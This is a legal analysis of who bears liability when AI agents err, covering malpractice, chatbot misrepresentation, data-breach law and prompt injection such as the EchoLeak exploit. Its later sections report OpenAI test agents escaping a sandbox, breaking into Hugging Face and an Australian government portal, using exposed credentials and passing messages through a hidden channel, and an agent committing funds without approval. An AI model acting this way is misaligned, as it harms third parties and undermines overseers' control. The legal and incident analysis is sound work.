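A business that loses money through an AI agent's mistake has a better claim if someone owed it a professional duty of care. That duty usually falls on the professional who used the agent, and rarely on the company that built it.

### The professional standard of care

Anyone who offers skilled services must use the skill and knowledge that competent members of the same profession normally have. Malpractice, or professional negligence, is a failure to meet that standard. Professionals do not promise success, so an accountant who takes a reasonable view of an unclear tax rule is not liable just because a court later disagrees.

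In an ordinary negligence case, jurors decide what a reasonable person would have done, and an industry's usual practice is only evidence of that. The classic example is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios, but Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a cheap precaution.

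Jurors cannot judge an audit or an operation from everyday experience, so a claimant against a professional normally needs an expert from the same field to explain what competent practitioners do. A claimant may not need an expert if anyone could see the mistake, such as a missed filing deadline. Custom carries more weight in professional cases than it did for the tugs, and in medicine it has often decided the case. Courts occasionally override it, as in *Helling v. Carey* (1974), where the Washington Supreme Court held eye doctors liable for not giving a young patient a cheap glaucoma test, although the profession did not routinely test people under 40.

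Accountants have had little time to develop a custom for checking agents, so an expert would probably compare the agent to a junior employee whose work needs review. If most firms come to check one entry in twenty, that may become the standard whether or not it catches enough mistakes. Amir, Chriki and Omer (2024) argue in *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* that liability discourages innovation and that courts' reliance on custom adds to this effect. For example, a firm that replaced human review with a more accurate automated check would depart from custom and have to defend that choice if something went wrong.

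A professional owes this duty mainly to the client. In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to let a lender sue a borrower's auditors for carelessness, even though the lender had relied on accounts they had certified. The court feared that auditors would otherwise owe unlimited sums to unlimited numbers of people. Later courts have allowed some claims by outsiders who the professional knew would rely on the work.

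Negligent misrepresentation is a related claim that does not require a professional and a client. According to *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), the claimant must prove that the defendant carelessly supplied false information in the course of business to guide others, and that the claimant justifiably relied on it and suffered a loss.

Both claims can succeed where the economic loss rule would defeat a product claim. People hire accountants to protect their money, so bad accountancy normally causes financial loss, and a duty that excluded such loss would give clients little protection. The professional also knows who the client is and can price the risk into the fee. In *Congregation of the Passion v. Touche Ross* (1994), the Illinois Supreme Court allowed a religious order to sue its accountants for financial loss because their duty to the client did not depend only on the contract. States disagree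 more about architects and engineers.

### Malpractice claims against software suppliers

Most American courts have refused to treat software companies as professionals. The leading case is *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register* (1979), where a business bought a computer system that never performed several of the functions the seller had promised. A federal court in New Jersey awarded damages for breach of warranty but rejected a claim of "computer malpractice". It reasoned that the work's technical complexity and importance to business did not justify a higher duty. Courts that follow it often point out that programmers need no licence and answer to no professional body.

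An Indiana appeals court came closer to accepting the idea in *Data Processing Services v. L.H. Smith Oil* (1986). It compared a programmer writing custom accounting software to a lawyer or doctor, and held the programmer to the skill of a competent member of the trade. But this duty came from the contract, so it would not help anyone outside the contract. In *Diversified Graphics v. Groves* (1989), a federal appeals court applied a professional standard to Ernst & Whinney, which had advised a client on acquiring a computer system. The firm's accountants already belonged to a profession with written standards for consulting.

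Plaintiffs cannot easily avoid these cases by claiming negligent misrepresentation. In *Black, Jackson & Simmons Insurance Brokerage v. IBM* (1982), an Illinois appeals court rejected such a claim over a disappointing computer system because the defendants were selling merchandise and their information was incidental to the sale. The vendor of an ordinary accounting agent could make the same argument. The argument is less convincing for a vendor that sells answers, such as the maker of a tax research agent.

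### When a professional uses the agent

An accounting firm that checks its agent's work competently will usually avoid liability even if a mistake gets through. The client then bears the loss, unless the firm promised a result in the contract or the client has a claim against the vendor. Negligence law always leaves this gap in compensation when the defendant took reasonable care. How closely the firm must check depends on what it can see. Yao compares the firm to a doctor relying on a radiologist's reading, who has to question a plainly unreasonable conclusion but can't repeat all the radiologist's work.

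The best-known example of professionals failing to check an AI's output is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). Lawyers for Roberto Mata, who had sued an airline over a knee injury, filed a brief citing judicial decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and accepted its answer that it was. The lawyers defended the citations even after the court and the airline questioned them. Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, but noted that using a reliable AI tool is not inherently improper.

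The fine in *Mata* punished the lawyers for misleading the court, not for malpractice, although lawyers often discuss the case as a malpractice decision. To win a malpractice claim, Mata would have had to show that competent lawyers would have got a better result. Judge Castel dismissed the injury claim because it was filed too late, so the invented cases probably did him no harm.

Court penalties still give lawyers a reason to check AI output, since they do not depend on a client's loss. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge removed a California lawyer from an insurance case over fictitious citations and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. Sometimes the threat to a lawyer's reputation matters more than the sum. Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations* reports that a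 Los Angeles judge set a penalty one cent below the amount that would have required a report to the State Bar. In both cases the lawyers paid the penalties, and the companies that made the AI paid nothing.

### When the system serves the client directly

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the software dealt directly with the customer, with no professional in between. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers could claim the discount up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. The airline refused to pay because its actual policy did not allow claims after travel.

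British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the website more than another. It awarded about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal's decisions do not bind courts, but California has since restricted a similar defence by statute. Yao explains that AB 316 stops companies that develop, modify or use an AI system from avoiding liability solely because the system acted autonomously.

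The decision sensibly places the loss on Air Canada, which wrote the fare rules and could have checked the chatbot's answers against them at little cost. Moffatt could afford to sue over a few hundred dollars because the tribunal's fees are low and it doesn't require a lawyer. The small, uncompensated harms that Shavell describes would be less of a problem if more victims could use such a tribunal.

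Legal and medical advice is harder for a customer to check. Amir and colleagues give the example of Joe, whose airline refuses to refund a $50 ticket. A lawyer would charge $500, so Joe gives up, but an AI legal service that charges $10 could make the claim worth pursuing even if its advice is sometimes wrong. The service may not be worth using if a mistake can cost Joe more than the ticket. In *Kruse v. Karlen* (2024), a Missouri appeals court ordered a man representing himself to pay $10,000 after he filed a brief full of fictitious citations. Amir and colleagues point out that such users lack the expertise to spot the errors. To recover their losses from the provider, they also need the legal help they could not afford in the first place, and the terms of service may describe the product as "legal information" and disclaim liability. Many providers are young companies without enough money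 to pay for a mistake that affects thousands of users.

Some claimants say the AI's maker was itself practising a profession. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman who died allege that ChatGPT effectively practised medicine without a licence when it designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication. The economic loss rule does not bar their claim, because they are suing over a death. A business that lost money by relying on bad legal or tax advice would have more need of the professional category to recover its loss.

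### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

The main test of this idea is Nippon Life Insurance Company of America's lawsuit against OpenAI over legal documents that ChatGPT wrote for Graciela Dela Torre. Dela Torre had settled a disability insurance claim against Nippon in January 2024. A year later, her lawyer told her that the case could not be reopened. According to the allegations recounted in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026), she gave ChatGPT the lawyer's correspondence and asked whether he had "gaslit" her. ChatGPT agreed that he had. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write a motion to reopen the case. After the judge refused, she brought Nippon into a second lawsuit. She eventually made more than 60 filings.

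Nippon sued OpenAI in a Chicago federal court on 4 March 2026. In its complaint, Nippon Life (2026) says that it spent about $300,000 dealing with the filings, and asks for that sum plus $10 million in punitive damages. It makes three claims:

- OpenAI interfered with the settlement contract by encouraging Dela Torre to break it.
- OpenAI helped her to abuse the legal process.
- OpenAI practised law in Illinois without a licence.

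None of these claims is for malpractice. Dela Torre received the advice, and lawyers ordinarily owe no duty of care to their client's opponent. Epstein Becker Green still reads the complaint as treating OpenAI as a service provider subject to professional liability. A ruling for Nippon could help future users who sue over bad advice, because courts sometimes hold unlicensed practitioners to professional duties. In *Biakanja v. Irving* (1958), the California Supreme Court allowed a woman to recover most of an inheritance from a notary who was not a lawyer and had prepared an invalid will.

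In May, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* reports that the company argued that ChatGPT is not a person, has no legal knowledge and does not practise law. It also said that users agree not to treat the output as professional advice, and that Dela Torre was responsible for her own filings. Mealey's' *OpenAI Says Law, Privilege Bar Insurer's Pro Se Legal Advice Suit* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI added that litigation privilege, which protects statements made in court proceedings, barred the claims.

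Nippon replied that the defendant is OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that the way OpenAI trained the model shows its intent. In August, Nippon asked to file another brief about OpenAI's comments on the July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company. Mealey's *Insurer Wants More Briefing After It Says Posthack Comments Show ChatGPT Intent* (2026) describes Nippon's argument that a program pursuing its own goals cannot be a mere tool. When Kalish's article appeared on 9 October 2026, the judge had not decided whether the case could go to trial.

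The argument that software is not a person may not defeat the licensing claim. In *In re Reynoso* (2007), a federal appeals court held that the company behind a bankruptcy website had practised law without a licence, because its software went beyond filling in forms and chose legal options for customers. Nippon may have made its case harder by relying on a statute about unlicensed individuals. Kalish notes that a separate 1917 Illinois law prohibits corporations from providing legal services, but Nippon did not use it.

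Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that *Nippon Life* is a product liability case because the problem was ChatGPT's design, not an invented fact. The paper may be right about the cause, but the economic loss rule would be an obstacle to a product claim because Nippon lost only money. The licensing claim would give OpenAI a reason to stop offering tailored legal help in Illinois, but no reason to make that help more accurate, because even excellent advice from an unlicensed provider is unlawful.

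### When the vendor acts for the employer

In law, an "agent" is anyone who acts on behalf of someone else, and a software vendor can be an agent in this older sense. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through recruitment software made by Workday. He says employers rejected him every time, once in the middle of the night and less than an hour after he applied.

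In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court for the Northern District of California, allowed Mobley to sue Workday for discrimination. Federal employment statutes extend an employer's duties to its agents, and Mobley had alleged that employers delegated candidate screening to Workday's software. Judge Lin contrasted this with a spreadsheet that only applies the employer's filter. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age discrimination claim. Neither ruling found that Workday had discriminated against anyone.

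*Mobley v. Workday* gives vendors a reason to be careful that malpractice law does not. A vendor that takes over a regulated decision may be directly liable to outsiders, and the liability limits in its contracts with employers do not bind those outsiders. The number of potential claimants is also very large, since Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the relevant period.

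However, the ruling depends on how employment statutes define an employer. An accounting client has no equivalent statute, so it would still need to show that the vendor owed it a duty. Vendors could also respond by changing who appears to decide. If a recruiter must click to confirm each rejection, the vendor can argue that it only supplied a tool, even if the recruiter confirms hundreds in an hour.

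### Yao's framework

Yao proposes that courts choose among these doctrines by asking who planned the step that caused the harm. The framework has three types of interaction and divides collaborative planning in two.

| Interaction | Who planned the step | Doctrine | Who is likely to be liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use | The user, who controls each step | Product defect and failure to warn | The maker, if the tool is defective |
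| Collaborative planning: the agent pursues a person's goal | The agent chose the means | The control test for independent contractors | The developer or deployer, unless the user approved the step |
| Collaborative planning: a person follows the agent's advice | The agent proposed the step and the person took it | Malpractice and negligent misrepresentation | The professional who ignored warnings, or the developer that hid uncertainty |
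| Autonomous drift | The agent, pursuing a goal that nobody gave it | Frolic and detour, then strict product liability | The developer |

The control test comes from the law on hiring people. A business that directs how its employees work is generally liable for their mistakes, but not for those of a contractor who chooses the method. In Yao's example, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, or about $31,000. Heyneman had chosen the goal but not the method, so Yao would hold responsible whoever let the agent make such commitments without a spending limit or confirmation. "Frolic and detour" is the rule that employers are not liable when employees abandon their work for their own purposes. Yao applies it to chatbots that drift into encouraging self-harm, as the claimant alleged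 in *Garcia*.

To classify a harmful step, Yao would have the court examine the agent's log and ask four questions:

1. Did a person set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of stated subgoals or actions connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's stated capabilities and permissions?
4. Was the step high-risk, for example because it was irreversible or affected other people, and did the agent take it without confirmation?

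The fourth question determines whether the agent should have asked first, but doesn't decide the type by itself. In the accounting example, someone told the agent to delete duplicates, and it deleted the originals in a mistaken attempt to do so, which makes this collaborative planning. If the agent had started deleting old tax returns to save storage space, it would look more like drift. But an agent could record that it removed the returns "to simplify the search for duplicates", which would connect the deletion to the original instruction. The classification may then depend on the agent's stated purpose, which may not be what produced its behaviour.

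The line between a professional service and pure tool use is also unclear. Yao treats *Mata* as a case of a person following an AI's advice. But the lawyer typed a question, received a text and decided whether to file it, which also fits Yao's definition of using a tool. The classification matters because negligent misrepresentation can cover purely financial loss, while product liability usually can't. Yao accepts that a single incident can pass through several types, and would classify each step separately. This is more realistic than applying one label to the whole incident, but it gives the parties more to dispute.

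The framework also leaves out too much about clients. Even if an accounting firm did not control how its agent worked, it promised the client competent accountancy. The firm cannot escape that duty by comparing the agent to a contractor, just as it could not by blaming a freelance bookkeeper.

Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard is easier to use, because it sets out what a careful developer should build:

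- **Confirmation before high-risk steps.** The agent describes what it is about to do and waits for approval.
- **Visible uncertainty.** The agent identifies its sources and how confident it is when someone might rely on its advice.
- **Checks during long tasks.** The agent periodically confirms that it is still pursuing the user's goal.
- **Reliable logs.** The developer or deployer keeps records that nobody can alter unnoticed. If they are missing, a court can draw conclusions against the company that controlled them.

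A court could look for these features without judging whether a particular output was reasonable. The features would also have helped the accounting client, because the agent would have asked before deleting anything. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex already ask for approval before some technical operations, although Yao notes that legally important steps may not trigger the same controls. Yao also concedes that nobody has tested the framework against court decisions, and that users may start approving everything by habit. If they do, a vendor could meet the standard and shift the blame to its customers without preventing many mistakes.

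### Whether the reviewer is the right person to hold responsible

Malpractice law gives the professional who reviews an agent's work a strong reason to be careful, and may leave the model's maker with little at stake. Suppose that for each client, the accounting firm's agent has a 2% chance each year of making a $50,000 tax mistake, an expected loss of $1,000. An accountant can review the agent's work for $300 and catch 80% of the mistakes. If the firm bears the losses, it will pay for the review, because its total expected cost falls from $1,000 to $500.

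Now suppose the vendor could reduce the chance of a mistake to 0.5% by spending $60 per client on better testing. The total cost without any review would then be $310. But malpractice law gives the vendor no reason to spend the $60. If the firm could recognise the better agent, it would pay up to $250 more for it. Otherwise, like the diners in Shavell's restaurant example, it cannot reward the more careful seller, and it keeps paying for reviews that better testing would have made unnecessary.

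There is still a good argument for leaving responsibility with the reviewer. Professionals know their clients, decide which tasks to give an agent, and can often catch a mistake with little effort. The lawyers in *Mata* could have looked up the cases in a few minutes, whereas no developer in 2023 knew how to completely stop a language model from inventing citations. American law already applies similar reasoning to prescription drugs. Yao explains that a manufacturer can satisfy its duty to warn the patient by adequately warning the doctor. A vendor that tells professionals where its agent is unreliable has a comparable argument for leaving the final check to them.

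This argument is strongest when the agent produces a draft, such as a brief that a lawyer can read before filing. It is weaker when the agent acts before anyone reviews its work, because an accountant who checks the ledger on Friday cannot prevent a deletion that happened on Tuesday. It is also weak when the user, like Dela Torre, has no professional training and no lawyer to check the work. In both situations the vendor or developer can often prevent the harm more cheaply, but malpractice law rarely gives either a reason to.

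## When it counts as a data incident

Whether an agent's failure counts as a data incident depends on what happened to data, not on whether the software was defective or a professional was careless. Legal definitions differ, so European law may treat an event as a breach when American law does not. Many definitions depend on whether someone had authority to use the data, which is hard to decide when a business has deliberately given its agent access.

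### Three definitions

Every American state requires businesses to tell people when someone has obtained certain personal data about them without permission. California's law, the first, took effect in 2003 and is fairly typical. It defines a breach as the unauthorised acquisition of computerised data that compromises the security, confidentiality or integrity of personal information. The law lists the kinds of information that count, mainly a person's name combined with something sensitive, such as a Social Security number, medical information, or a bank account number with its access code. A username with its password also counts.

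Suppose the accounting firm's agent emails one client's personal tax return to another client. The recipient has acquired a name and a Social Security number without permission, so the firm must notify the person on the return. Many states would excuse the firm from notifying if harm was unlikely, but California would not. State laws also generally exempt encrypted data, though this helps less with agents, which usually need to read data unencrypted and so leak it unencrypted. If the agent deletes the client's invoices instead, no breach has occurred, because nobody has acquired anything.

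California's list can also leave out leaks that sound serious. Li describes Moltbook, a forum for AI agents whose founder said he had written none of its code. Within days of its launch in January 2026, security researchers found an exposed database key that gave access to 35,000 email addresses, 1.5 million authentication tokens and private messages between agents. An email address alone is not on the list. The tokens would count only if a court treated them like passwords.

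The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is much broader. It defines personal data as any information about an identifiable person. A personal data breach is a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of such data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access, so a breach can occur without anyone obtaining the data. The deleted invoices would count if they named individual customers, but not if they contained only company names and prices. European regulators' guidance treats even a temporary loss of access as a breach that the business must record, although it may not have to report the breach if it has a good backup. The United Kingdom uses the same definition.

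The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, applies to the person who accesses a computer, not the business that holds the data. The Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation, or to exceed authorised access, and obtain information. Other provisions cover damage, which means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data or a system. Each offence has a mental element, such as intent, so an honest accident is not a crime.

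| Event | Typical state breach law | GDPR | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent leaks customer records | Yes, if an outsider obtains listed personal data | Yes | Not usually, because the agent had access and nobody intended the leak |
| It deletes business records | No | Only if they contain personal data | Not usually, for the same reasons |
| It uses valid credentials for a wrong purpose | Only if an outsider obtains listed personal data | Often, if it opens or alters personal data that it should not | Not if the deployer gave it those credentials; possibly if it found someone else's |
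| It enters a stranger's system | Yes, if it obtains listed personal data | Yes, if it reaches personal data | The entry lacks authority, but someone must have intended it |

### Why authorisation is hard to apply to agents

Hacking laws are written for outsiders who get past a barrier. The accounting firm's agent had no barrier to get past, because the firm had given it permission to change the ledger. It used that permission to delete the invoices.

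The firm could argue that its permission covered only duplicates. The US Supreme Court rejected similar reasoning in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for police work. The court held that he had not exceeded authorised access, because the Act covers people who obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not people who misuse information they are entitled to see. The majority feared that a broader reading could make a criminal of an employee who read the news on a work computer. An instruction to touch only duplicates resembles a workplace policy. An account that cannot open the original invoices is a much clearer barrier, though the court did not decide whether a contractual limit could also count.

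When an agent acts on someone else's system, the user's permission may not be enough. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), Facebook users had let another company collect data through their accounts. A federal appeals court held that the company lacked authorisation once Facebook had told it to stop. Amazon made a similar argument when it sued Perplexity in November 2025 over a shopping agent that used customers' accounts. The Australian who wanted a place in a fitness class could let an agent use his own account, but he could not authorise it to change another person's booking.

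### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an attacker who never enters the system hides hostile instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them as though they came from its user. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites an exploit of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and files. Researchers at the security firm Aim Labs showed that an email could make Copilot disclose sensitive information without the user's knowledge, a vulnerability they called EchoLeak. Microsoft fixed the vulnerability in 2025 and said it had not affected any customers.

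If a criminal had used EchoLeak to obtain Social Security numbers, state notification laws would have applied easily, because the criminal had no right to the data. It makes no difference that the company's own assistant sent it. The hacking law is less certain to apply, because anyone may send an email and Copilot had permission to open the files. Researchers at the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab argue that hacking has traditionally meant bypassing a computer's security, and that courts do not treat every trick as hacking. In 2013, for example, federal prosecutors dropped hacking charges against two men who had exploited a bug in video poker machines by pressing buttons that any player could press. A court might distinguish EchoLeak from that case because poker players are entitled to use the machine, while the sender of the email has no right to see the files. Even then, until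 someone finds the sender, the business that held the data bears the cost.

That business may not be the party best able to prevent the attack. Ezell and colleagues point out that better filtering of an agent's inputs can complement limits on the websites it visits. They also warn against giving an agent more tools than its task requires. A deployer can restrict tools and websites, but the vendor is usually better placed to improve the filtering. Microsoft's repair protected all Copilot customers at once. If criminals had attacked first, each customer would have had to investigate and notify people separately.

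### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) says it was testing its models' hacking ability in an environment without direct internet access, with the usual filters against high-risk activity switched off. The agents got out of that environment and searched for the answers to the test. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, explains that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to break into another company's servers. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) considers the case notable because no malicious person appears to have started the attack and no person directed its individual steps.

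Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it. On 16 July, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that someone had gained access to some internal datasets and credentials. The company had told law enforcement but did not yet know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said publicly that its own models were responsible. OpenAI says its security team had noticed the activity internally, but Reuters' sources, cited in ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*, say OpenAI knew nothing until after the attack was over. On 28 July, OpenAI added that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services, and that it was notifying the services' owners.

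*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the agents also reached five customer datasets, which appeared to relate to the test. Any duty to notify those customers under breach laws fell on Hugging Face, the victim of the attack. Test material is unlikely to include Social Security numbers, so state law may not have required Hugging Face to notify any individuals.

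OpenAI's own reporting duties came from newer AI safety laws. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", which fall into four categories. Three of these require actual harm, with bodily injury as the minimum. The fourth applies when a model deceives its developer to escape control, if this happens outside a test designed to produce that behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the incident met every part of this definition. A California emergency services official told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

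Both judgments came before OpenAI and METR, a research nonprofit, published detailed reports on 26 August. The reports described agents leaving messages for one another through a hidden channel, which strengthens the case for deception, though the risk of catastrophe is still harder to show.

### Whether a company can hack by accident

Federal officials have not publicly treated the incident as a crime. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order telling the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, *AI Gone Rogue*, 2026). But Tucker reports in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026) that the FBI had announced no investigation by 24 September. FBI director Kash Patel suggested that the bureau would pursue people who create models to commit crimes.

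The main obstacle is the Act's mental element. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) cites Justice Department policy that prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI directed the agents towards Hugging Face. Paul Ohm, a law professor, told a Senate hearing that the published reports would read like an indictment if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". The replacement matters because a company can be criminally liable for what its employees knowingly do at work, whereas an AI agent is not a legal person and the law does not currently attribute its knowledge to the company. Some agents described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical" in their written reasoning, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026),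 but Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, told Tucker that it would be hard to attribute an agent's intentions to its developer.

Cohen and colleagues see a way around this difficulty. One provision of the Act applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". They argue that testing a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and some connection to outside networks could be reckless. However, recklessness here concerns only the damage, and the access must still be intentional. They also cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program had spread across university, government and military computers. But Robert Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers and misjudged only how much harm it would do, whereas OpenAI had tried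 to contain its agents.

The Act also allows civil suits, usually by victims who lost at least $5,000 within a year. The costs of investigating an intrusion and restoring systems count toward that amount. Hugging Face hired forensic specialists and rebuilt the compromised machines, so it could probably meet the threshold. It would still have to prove a violation, including the required mental state. The Act bars civil claims for negligent software design, so Hugging Face would have to base its claim on how OpenAI ran the test rather than how it built the models.

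OpenAI's prior knowledge could help such a claim. Bot Mutiny reports allegations that the agents had reached the internet by 26 May, and that OpenAI took a compromised internal tool offline on 5 July but resumed testing two days later. Elimu Kajunju, a cybersecurity lawyer, told Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an incident could plead ignorance. This argument will become stronger with each new case, but it also gives companies a reason not to monitor their agents closely, because a company that discovers an escape can no longer say it did not know escapes happen. Courts treat deliberate blindness as knowledge, but they do not usually treat ordinary carelessness that way.

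Hugging Face has not sued. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he saw no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI has since given the company special access to its models for defensive work. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI on 29 September. It alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, which lets the owners of computers and data sue but does not let bystanders do so. LASST therefore relies on the state's unfair competition law, as the Irreplaceable Education Fund and others did in their November suit against five AI companies.

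LASST must show that it was itself injured. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours to briefing officials and the public about the incident. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can sue over staff time spent countering a threat to its mission, as long as the work was not preparation for the lawsuit.

LASST also relies on AB 316, but that statute only removes the defence that the AI acted autonomously. The computer crime law still applies only to someone who "knowingly" accesses a computer, so LASST has to prove knowing access. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Even if LASST wins, Hugging Face will receive no money, because the suit seeks an injunction, not damages.

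### The Australian Medicare portal

Another OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, but the government did not learn of it until September. The site publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and belongs to an agency called Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament:

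- On 19 June, an internal agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It broke into the portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.
- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident during a review of past tests and training runs.
- On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public.
- On 11 September, almost 36 hours later, staff found the email in a daily check. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September.
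- The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI's email.

The government made the breach public later that month. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's response. OpenAI had waited about four weeks after recording the incident to send the email, during which Services Australia did not know about a weakness that someone else could have used.

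No breach-notification law clearly required OpenAI to write sooner. Australia's scheme requires notification only from the organisation that holds the personal information, and only when serious harm to someone is likely. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or other personal information. If that is right, Services Australia had no duty under the scheme either. Like its American counterpart, the Australian offence of unauthorised access requires prosecutors to prove that someone intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. The government responded with a taskforce and a rapid review, and the incident has strengthened its case for AI safety legislation in 2027.

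Notification law has the same weakness in both cases. The developer may be the first to know that its agent has entered someone else's system, but the system's owner has the duty to notify and may not know about the entry.

### Who has duties, and what a breach costs

Data law works best when the business that deployed the agent also holds the data, because that business then has to take reasonable security measures in advance. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can take action against companies with poor security. Some industries have stricter rules. For example, an FTC rule requires firms that prepare personal tax returns to have a written security programme.

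Since January 2026, a Californian business has had to notify the people affected by a data breach within 30 days. It must also tell the attorney general if the breach involves more than 500 residents. Under the GDPR, a business must normally tell the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected.

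A vendor that stores or processes data for the deployer generally has to report a breach to the deployer, which then notifies everyone else. The GDPR also makes the vendor directly responsible for its own security. A developer that supplies a model but never handles the deployer's data usually has none of these duties. Contracts can shift some of the deployer's costs to the vendor or developer, and vendors often accept a higher liability cap for data breaches than for other failures.

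Under the GDPR, a regulator can fine a company up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for inadequate security or late notification. These limits double for violations of the regulation's basic principles. American regulators often negotiate settlements. In 2019, for example, the credit bureau Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million after attackers took data on about 147 million people.

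People whose data leaked can also sue, but in American federal courts they must show a concrete harm. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Supreme Court let 1,853 of them claim damages because the bureau had sent their reports to other businesses. The other 6,332 could not, because nobody outside the bureau had seen the false alerts. Lower courts disagree about how likely identity theft must be before someone can sue over a leak.

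The economic loss rule is another obstacle, though not everywhere. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court allowed employees to sue a hospital group for negligence over stolen data, even though their losses were only financial. EU law is more favourable to claimants. In a 2023 case about an attack on Bulgaria's tax authority, the EU's Court of Justice held that a well-founded fear of misuse can itself count as damage, and that the organisation holding the data must prove its security was adequate.

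California avoids part of the problem by fixing damages in advance. If poor security at a larger business lets someone steal listed personal data, each customer can claim between about $100 and $800 without proving any loss. A car rental company might keep the driving licence numbers of 100,000 Californians and use an agent with a 0.5% chance each year of leaking them all. Even at $100 each, a leak would cost the company $10 million, so the expected cost is $50,000 a year. The company then has good reason to spend $20,000 on keeping the agent away from the numbers, even if no customer ever suffers identity theft.

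### Mistakes that expose no personal data

The rental company has no similar reason under data law to stop the agent from cancelling 10,000 valid bookings, because nobody has obtained the customers' data. The stranded customers may still have claims under their contracts. American data law therefore encourages deployers to control what leaves their systems, such as email attachments and uploads, more than what the agent does inside them. The GDPR also covers accidental deletion and requires businesses to be able to restore personal data, so a European deployer has a legal reason to keep backups, though only of records about people.

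A failure can easily fall outside this category, as Li's hypothetical cases show. An agent that leaks its workspace credentials causes a data incident, but one that misreads an inbox and sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong claimant makes a professional error. If an agent tells another agent which clients its owner is working for, the disclosure could be either, and whether a cyber policy pays for it depends on how the policy defines a data incident. When an accounting firm's agent pays $50,000 to the wrong supplier, it has usually exposed no personal data, so neither the firm nor the agent's vendor has anything to report.

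## How contracts between businesses move the loss

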